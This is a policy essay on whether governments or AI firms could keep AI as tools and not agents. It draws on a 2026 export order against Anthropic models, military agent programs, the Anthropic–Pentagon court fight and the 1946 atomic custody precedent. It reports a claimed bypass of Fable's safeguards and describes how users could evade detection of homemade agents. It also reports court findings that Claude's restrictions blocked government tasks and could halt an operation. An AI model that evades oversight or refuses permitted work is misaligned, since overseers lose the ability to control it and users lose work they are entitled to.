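Congress could settle most of these doubts with a statute, as it did in 1946 when it banned private ownership of the material for atomic bombs. Freedom of speech might still limit such a statute. If courts treat a model's answers as protected speech, a licensing agency would need clear standards and quick decisions, and companies would need a right to appeal. A flat ban on software that acts on its own might be easier to defend than a rule about what models may tell people, since running a command looks less like speech than giving an answer.

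### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. The requirement applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models on.

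The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

The department could act this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. The department had often sent them to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that a department official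 later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to.

The legal basis was much weaker. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that one of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered all foreigners everywhere. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up.

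The government could reply that users can still copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, by analogy with ordinary programs. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

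A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later the department let selected partners use Mythos again, and on June 30 it withdrew the order. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the episode lasted 18 days. The models returned on July 1, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

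The American government can take a model off the market in an evening, if one company runs it and that company obeys. The order's end after 18 days is harder to interpret. Officials wanted a flaw fixed, not a lasting ban, so ending the order once the flaw was fixed would not be a failure. But they were also under pressure to end it quickly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that the government wanted a fast settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That ban covered two models from one company, whose customers could use its older models or switch to OpenAI. A tool-only rule would take agents from every company's customers at once, and the government would face complaints from all of them.

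Export law would also be a poor basis for a longer ban. It restricts foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic had no way to tell them from foreign users. Given a few months, a company could check its customers' passports and go back to selling agents to citizens.

Later in June the government got a similar result without an order. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of partners. Officials approved a broad release by July 8. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that companies now treat such requests as orders because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The president's June 2 executive order had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.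 The administration reportedly settled the details of its "voluntary" review system in August but still hadn't published them in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

An official can use this informal power to hold back a model with a phone call and release it the same way, so it is a weak basis for a policy that has to last. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve one company's model while blocking a competitor's, perhaps because he had invested in the approved company. Under a tool-only policy, an exemption to sell agents would be worth a great deal of money, and companies would lobby hard for one. A published law with no exemptions would take longer to set up, but a president couldn't quietly waive it in exchange for favors.

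### Why agents are harder to ban than a model

The June order named two models, and both ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. But users can turn a tool into an agent just by adding a wrapper that carries out the tool's instructions. Programmers can write a basic wrapper in an afternoon, or ask the tool to write it.

The company that sells the tool sees only questions and answers. Someone who asks how to find every file that mentions a certain customer should get the same command whether a person will type it or a program will run it. The company could make its model refuse to write commands, but then the tool would be nearly useless to programmers.

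An AI company could look for homemade agents by their pattern of use, since they send many requests in quick succession, each containing the result of the last. If 1 percent of a million accounts ran homemade agents, a detector that caught 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the others would report 9,000 offenders and 19,800 innocent customers. The company would have to investigate all of them or close many innocent customers' accounts. Offenders could also slow their programs down or spread the work over several accounts.

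A more drastic remedy is for the leader to offer the tool only through its own app, with a daily limit on questions, and stop selling access for use in other people's programs. That would stop most homemade agents, though a determined user can write software that clicks through an app. It would also stop hospitals and banks from building ordinary chatbots on the model. A private leader that depended as heavily as Anthropic does on customers who pay by usage could hardly afford this. A tax-funded government project could, which is one of the clearer advantages of public money.

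None of these measures works on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. There is no account to close and no company to send a letter to. The best open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the best one, from China, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale at the start of December. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

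Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months. If so, a model three months behind the best one can handle tasks about 60 percent as long, and a model six and a half months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. These conversions are rough because the two gaps come from other kinds of tests. Still, a citizen willing to break the law could download a fairly good agent, and a domestic tool-only policy would not stop foreign developers from publishing the next version.

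The state does have one good way to reach these models, through the computers that run them. The largest models need expensive chips, and thousands of agents working at once need a data center, which is hard to hide and uses a lot of electricity. The American government already regulates chips for other reasons. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported that a November rule extends these controls by requiring exporters to get a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A state could require domestic data centers to report what their customers run, though their owners would have the same trouble telling an agent from a busy chatbot.

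A ban can also achieve much without perfect obedience. Large companies have lawyers and insurers, and most of them wouldn't build their business on illegal software. If the main worry is that agents will take over much of the economy's work before anyone knows how to control them, a law that banks and manufacturers obey would prevent a good deal of that, even if hobbyists kept running agents. It would do less against a single dangerous agent, since criminals would be the least likely to give theirs up.

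### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The history of public-key cryptography shows how long a state can keep an invention to itself and how little that may achieve. Public-key cryptography lets anyone encrypt a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. People who have never met can therefore communicate securely, and most internet commerce depends on this. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed around 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974, but GCHQ classified all three men's work.

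In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who knew nothing of the British work, published the same idea and a method very like Williamson's. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), quotes an internal memorandum of October 1976 that concluded the technique was "a 'SECRET' no longer". Three years later, an NSA mathematician warned that the agency's technical advantage would erode as outsiders discovered what it already knew.

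GCHQ's monopoly on the technique lasted three years, counted from Cocks's method, but the agency kept its secret even after the technique was published. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how Ellis had invented it. Ellis answered that Diffie had invented it. The agency admitted its earlier work only in December 1997, about 27 years after Ellis's first paper and 21 years after the technique was published.

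GCHQ may not have been very tempted to use the public-key cryptography it kept secret. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) argues that the British found the mathematics without seeing what it was for. Soldiers get their keys through a chain of command and rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, so the agency had little use for a way to do that. The first military device to use public-key cryptography appeared in the 1980s, after academics had explained the technology. GCHQ's silence is good evidence that a state can keep its staff quiet for decades. It is much weaker evidence that a state could leave AI agents unused, because people in government can already see what agents are for.

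Britain also could have done little about Diffie and Hellman, who were in California. The NSA was better placed, and it argued with academics about whether they could publish without its consent, but their work came out anyway. An AI leader's rivals are easier to watch than Diffie and Hellman were, because they need a data center and not just pencil and paper. But the leader would have as little control over a rival abroad as GCHQ had over researchers at Stanford.

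### Whether a state obeys its own rules

A state that managed to hold its citizens to tools would also have to hold its own agencies to them, and there is evidence from environmental regulation that public bodies are worse than companies at following rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how well public and private owners of similar facilities complied with American environmental law. It used records on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

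The public facilities did worse on every measure. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance, and 20 percent more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones and were 29 percent more likely to break monitoring rules. These differences are relative, so if 10 in 100 private facilities had a high-priority violation, 12 in 100 public ones would.

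Regulators were also more lenient with public violators. According to Indiana University's summary of the study, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, public violators of the Clean Air Act were 20 percent less likely to be fined than private ones. Combining this with the higher rate of public violations suggests that a public plant or hospital was fined roughly 13 percent less often overall. The gap was small for other penalties. Public violators were 1 percent less likely to receive any punitive sanction under the Clean Air Act, and public water utilities were 3 percent less likely to face formal enforcement.

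In *Environmental Regulation*, a shorter account of the work, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) explain why this happens. A private firm can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or rates. The people the regulator is supposed to protect end up paying a public agency's fines. A regulator also cannot credibly threaten to close an agency that provides something essential; as they put it, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

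The first of these reasons mostly doesn't apply to a tool-only policy, because an agency needs no new equipment to avoid using agents. It would lose the time agents save, though, and might have to ask for money to hire more staff. The other two reasons apply almost unchanged. Nobody would shut down a tax office for letting an agent process returns, and a fine would only move money from one part of the budget to another. The figure on monitoring is perhaps the most worrying. A utility breaks monitoring rules when it fails to test its water or report the results, and a ban on agents would depend on similarly routine records of which software each office ran and who approved each action.

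The comparison is limited because many of the public owners were cities and other local governments, which answered to a separate regulator with its own staff, under a law they had not written. A national AI project would be a single organization close to the head of government. If it had written its own tool-only rule, its managers might believe in that rule more than the managers of a town's waterworks believe in federal testing schedules. But a regulator that hesitates to fine a small town would probably hesitate more to punish a project the president favored, if the project had an outside regulator at all.

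A private leader under a firm regulator might therefore keep to tools more reliably than a state-run project, because the state can fine or close a company with much less harm to itself. Konisky warned against concluding that governments should simply privatize what they regulate, since privatizing can reduce accountability. The two researchers suggest paying public bodies to comply, or changing regulators' incentives to act against them. For a tool-only policy, that could mean funding the extra clerks agencies would need and having inspectors report to someone other than the minister who runs the project.

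## Demand for agents from the military and the civil service

If a state allowed AI tools but not agents, the armed forces would have the strongest case for an exemption of any agency. Lacking agents would slow a tax office down, but it could make an army lose to one that has them. For a leading private company, the military is a customer whose request it can refuse, though it would lose something by doing so. A government-run project would get the same request from another part of its own government, usually one that answers to the same president.

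### Why advice can come too late

An anti-ship missile that flies at 800 meters a second and appears over the horizon 30 kilometers away will arrive in less than 40 seconds. Nobody can read advice about several such missiles and approve a response to each in that time. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can therefore detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Most military decisions allow more time, but a slow one can still be useless. If a mobile rocket launcher drives off fifteen minutes after firing, a headquarters that takes twenty minutes to find it and order a strike will be too late to destroy it.

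An AI that only advises also needs a working connection to the person who decides. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Engineers have responded with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, and with software that steers the drone through the last part of an attack after the link fails.

Large numbers of decisions are hard for people to review even when there is time and a good connection. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking each of 1,000 proposed targets needs about five and a half hours. The army can assign more officers, let each of them check less carefully, or let the software decide. Officers who check less carefully soon approve targets out of habit, like a user who clicks "accept" two hundred times in an afternoon.

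A tool-only policy would allow much of this autonomy. The Phalanx gun and a drone that homes in on a tank both act alone, but neither is general-purpose, and engineers could use an AI tool to design better ones. The policy conflicts with military demand when a general-purpose model would run a whole operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas described how the military could use Claude to classify an object as a target, determine that the conditions for attacking it were satisfied, and launch the strike.

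Militaries are probably more tempted to use agents for less dramatic staff work. A headquarters employs hundreds of people to read reports, send aircraft on reconnaissance, move fuel and rewrite the plan when a bridge goes down. An agent could do most of this work overnight, while a tool could only advise on each step.

### Fear of an enemy's agents

Officers may want agents mainly because they think an enemy has them. Suppose that facing an enemy's agents without having any would do harm *H*, while adopting agents would lead to accidents that do harm *C*. If officers believe with probability *p* that the enemy has agents, they will prefer to adopt them whenever *pH* is greater than *C*. If *H* is twenty times *C*, a probability just over 5 percent is enough. This simple model optimistically assumes that a country's own agents would cancel the enemy's advantage completely, but it shows how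 little evidence officers would need to favor adoption.

Secrecy makes it very hard to bring *p* below 5 percent. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 50 and 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, with new satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. By then, fear of a "missile gap" had already been an issue in a presidential election and helped to justify a large American missile program.

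Satellite images could correct that mistake because launch pads are large and stay in place. They can also show where a data center is, but not whether its computers are running a chatbot or planning an air campaign. Inspectors inside the building wouldn't learn much more, since the owner could change the software after they left.

A leader that did hold back agents would have the same difficulty proving it. Its rivals couldn't see what ran on its classified networks, so they would have reason to assume it was using agents. They might then build their own, as the leader had feared.

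The managers of a government-run project would have the advantage of being able to read and dispute secret estimates of what rivals have, whereas a company usually has to take an official's word for it. But the officers defending those estimates would get far more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one.

### The strategy of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his senior officials and commanders a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025, was to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wrote that the United States already led its adversaries in military AI but would be in a race for the foreseeable future. He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an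 AI system reliably do what people intend. If this is typical, a long lead reduces the military's sense of urgency less than one might hope.

Two of the seven projects that Hegseth named to set the pace have agents in their names. Agent Network develops agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. The project therefore covers both decision support, which is a job for a tool, and agents that carry out the kill chain, which are far from tools. Enterprise Agents is for office work and is supposed to produce a standard way to build and deploy agents quickly and securely across the department.

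A third project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Units test ideas, and the department expands those that work. Swarm Forge could rely solely on narrow systems such as homing drones, so it conflicts less clearly with a tool-only policy than Agent Network does.

The rest of the memo discourages anyone in the department from holding back. Each project had to report progress monthly and give a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth wanted suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A leader that left its old agents on the market but offered newer models only as tools would be a poor fit for such a customer. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use an AI system and what effect it has. If a military exercise doesn't make meaningful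 use of AI and autonomous systems, officials will review its budget.

Hegseth also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" under the department's head of research and engineering, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from a statute. The board could therefore waive a tool-only policy set by a department directive, or probably even one promised by the secretary, but not one set by an act of Congress. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers couldn't forbid anything the law allows.

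The department has adopted agents more slowly than the memo called for. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted an official who said in September that he still couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. He said he got as much done in twenty minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's impression, and the department had been training sailors to build agents in July. But his account suggests that some of the demand comes from ordinary staff who have seen what agents do elsewhere, not only from the secretary.

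Hegseth went further on September 30, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command with its own general and budget would keep advocating for more autonomy even if a later secretary disagreed.

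### Rules that keep people in the decision

Armed forces have also accepted limits on autonomy. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, has required that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Most new weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems, such as the Phalanx guns on ships.

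The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate" human judgment, and a commander who decides where and when to release a weapon may meet that standard without anyone approving every shot. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The rule has some value because it slows adoption and makes particular people responsible for it, but it is much weaker than a tool-only policy.

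The future of the weapons directive is also uncertain. In a memorandum signed on June 5, 2026, President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He also ordered an update of the directive, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The following month, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, but wanted officials to update the existing definitions instead of replacing them. An update could tighten the directive, but that seems unlikely under an administration that has told its soldiers to take more risks with AI.

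Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for restraint. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That December, Congress included a similar principle in the defense act as a statement of policy. Soviet leaders faced a harder choice in the 1980s, when they feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a reply. They built a system called Perimeter to launch the remaining missiles if that happened. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, they considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to officers in a bunker.

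The Lima statement is not a treaty and has no inspections, and Biden left office two months later, so its effect depends on whether the US and Chinese governments still want to follow it. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which presidents have strong reasons to keep for themselves. An agent could sort the radar warnings, draft the options and rank them without violating it. A tool-only policy would require soldiers to give up agents in thousands of decisions that never reach a president.

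### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 Anthropic and the American military fought over how far a supplier can limit a state's use of its AI. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It sells agents and was willing to let the military use them, so the dispute was about limits on particular uses and doesn't test a tool-only policy.

The most detailed account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The military had its own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025, and in July Anthropic won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example,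 but they always excluded the two uses.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude before the model went on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up all but two, which covered autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

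On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are somewhat inconsistent, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

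Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

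The government's main argument was about who runs a war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes the group's position that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

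People who favor a tool-only policy should probably accept part of this argument, since few of them would want an AI company to choose which battles an elected government may fight. Anthropic replied that it had no such power. It said that it couldn't see the military's prompts or change a model once the military had it, and that it had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

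### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the California case. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated the statute it was issued under, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models. Her order allowed the department to choose another supplier but not to impose broad penalties on Anthropic.

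On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in the other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had good reason to see such a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make an operation fail.

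The two courts interpreted some of the same events very differently. In the California case, the government complained about refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Lin also noted that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the operation abroad.

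They also disagreed about the motive. Katsas relied on the order of events, as a long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department had given it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The department acted only when the company rejected a term the department considered essential. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, didn't reach that question, because she thought the statute didn't authorize the designation at all. According to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), she read the statute as a response to worries about hostile states, not about contractors that openly enforce their own terms.

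Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

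For now, the government can keep Claude out of the military's systems under the 2018 law. For a company that sells only tools, not agents, the most important legal question is whether refusing a contract term can count as a supply-chain risk. If the ruling stands, an American company of this kind could also be designated a supply-chain risk for forbidding the military to build agents from its tools.

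### Who is able to refuse

Anthropic's refusal cost it a contract worth at most $100 million a year, well under 1 percent of its annualized revenue that February. The designation was a much bigger threat. In court, the company presented evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its annualized revenue still grew almost sixfold between February and the end of October, but a company whose growth had stalled might have given in.

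But the refusal didn't keep AI out of the two uses. By September 10 the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and Michael told reporters that people on Maven, the military's main system for intelligence and targeting, preferred OpenAI's newer models. He also said relying on one model had been a mistake and the department would now keep several. So the next supplier to refuse will have less influence than Anthropic did.

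Several companies had models about as good as Anthropic's, so Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had many other suppliers. But if the next best model were two years behind the leader's, switching would hurt the military, and officials would have more reason to compel the leader than to drop it. They stayed interested in Anthropic's best work even after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed collaboration on Mythos with Amodei, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. Under Trump's June memorandum, suppliers also need the government's approval to disable or degrade a model that soldiers depend on. The memorandum wouldn't force a tool-only leader to build agents, but it would make it hard to withdraw any that the military already had.

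A government-run project has no customer to lose and usually no right to refuse a request. The president can replace a director who objects. The project couldn't sue the government for violating its free speech, because it is part of the government. The public might never hear about the disagreement. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic led to published emails, two long rulings and wide press coverage, so citizens know what the Pentagon asked for and why the company objected. The same quarrel inside a state project would probably take place in a classified meeting and end much sooner.

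The same chain of command could also protect a tool-only policy. A president who believed in that policy could order the armed forces to do without agents, and they would have to obey. If a company refused to supply agents, the armed forces would get them from somebody else. The state's restraint would therefore achieve more while it lasted, but it would last only until the president gave in to the generals or a new president took over.

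Congress could strengthen the restraint by giving the project a legal right to refuse, as it did for a time when it kept atomic bombs in civilian hands, but legislators don't always want to. The European Union's AI Act, one of the strictest laws on the subject, excludes systems used exclusively for defense or national security. As Constantin points out, a European company that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on. A legislature that allowed its citizens only AI tools, not agents, might well make the same exception, which would permit the most dangerous agents.

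### Agents for the civil service

Civilian departments want agents because they have backlogs and limited budgets. Citizens who can get an agent to book a holiday will also wonder why a permit takes six weeks. In its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, promised to automate all of its government's processes, at a cost of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion). Its public services app has a feature called AutoGov, which can renew licenses and pay bills without a new request each time. AutoGov is closer to a standing order at a bank than to a general-purpose agent, but a government that tries to automate everything will soon reach tasks too complex for that kind of system.

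The United States has no comparable plan for its whole government, but its agencies had taken up AI widely by early 2026. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. According to Judge Lin's order, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Health and Human Services cut off access when Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. Many agency employees were probably just using a chatbot, but they would still be the natural first users of agents, as programmers were in private companies.

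A private leader could turn away military and civil service departments fairly easily, since they would mostly go to another supplier. A government-run project would get requests from all of them, and the finance ministry would support them because replacing clerks with agents would save money. No single request would look dangerous. Agents that schedule hospital appointments or check invoices are easy to defend, but after a few dozen such exceptions the project would be running much of the state with agents.

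One reason civil demand for agents is easier to resist than military demand is that civil mistakes become public, while nobody would be notified of a mistake by an agent on a classified network. From 2015, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to calculate whether people on welfare owed money. It wrongly demanded repayment from more than 400,000 of them. Although the program did only one narrow calculation and was not an agent, officials kept it going for about four years because they expected it to save money. But the people who received the demands knew that something was wrong. They complained and sued, and the government eventually settled for about A$1.8 billion.

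## How the American atomic monopoly kept and lost its limits after 1946

The American atomic program is the closest precedent for a government-run AI project that holds something back. The state owned the technology, a civilian agency ran it, and private companies couldn't have it. The United States also had a clear lead, because no other country had an atomic bomb until August 1949. Until then, civilians kept the bombs, no American laboratory was working all-out on a hydrogen bomb, and no company could sell atomic power. By the end of 1954 the government had begun to hand the bombs to the armed forces, ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and opened atomic power to industry.

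### What the Atomic Energy Act gave to civilians

After the war, Congress argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. It rejected a bill that would have let serving officers run the new agency and passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill instead. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which gave them more protection than most agency heads have.

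The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's bombs, factories and secrets at the start of 1947. It owned all fissionable material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium that explode in an atomic bomb) and every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. Companies could run those plants under contract but not own them. Anyone who wanted to use atomic energy commercially needed a license. The commission couldn't issue one until it had reported to Congress on the social, political, economic and international effects of that use, and Congress had been in session for ninety days after receiving the report. A government that wanted to keep AI agents off the market could copy this procedure. Legislators would then have time to block an exemption, which they don't have when an official makes the arrangement with a company by phone.

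Congress restricted the armed forces much less. The commission could refuse a general who asked for bombs, but the president could direct it "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought necessary for national defense. He didn't have to report to Congress, wait ninety days or persuade the commissioners. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a reference page by President and the Bomb on presidential control of nuclear weapons, notes that the act also contained no rule about when anyone could use the bombs.

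### Truman's refusal in 1948

At first there was little to hand over. In April 1947 the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Harry Truman that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent team available to assemble them. The written report left the number blank, and Truman was shocked to hear it, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret Pentagon history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

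The armed forces had wanted the bombs back since December 1946. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The officers had two good answers. People who might use a weapon in battle need to have handled, assembled and repaired it beforehand. And two organizations that share control of a weapon may fail to act in an emergency because each is unsure of the other's role. General Kenneth Nichols, who drafted the military's case in 1948, wanted a single chain of command from the president down to the units that would fight.

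In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. On July 21 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, formally asked him for custody of the whole stockpile, with the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the three service secretaries. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, brought the other commissioners to the meeting and argued that custody was a question of national policy, which only the president could settle. The meeting lasted fifteen minutes, according to Lilienthal's notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948, National Security Archive).

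The military's presentation to Truman went badly, as the nuclear weapons historian Wellerstein (2025) recounts in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. When the secretary of the Air Force compared the bomb to a product that improves once salesmen hear from customers, Truman answered that it "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, complained that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, which made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Finance officials at a tool-only AI project would probably recognize this argument. Forrestal's note, the National Security Archive's *Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), records Truman's answer that responsibility for using the bomb was his and he proposed to keep it.

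Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had decided against military custody. He gave Forrestal four reasons in a letter that August: public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the general world situation.

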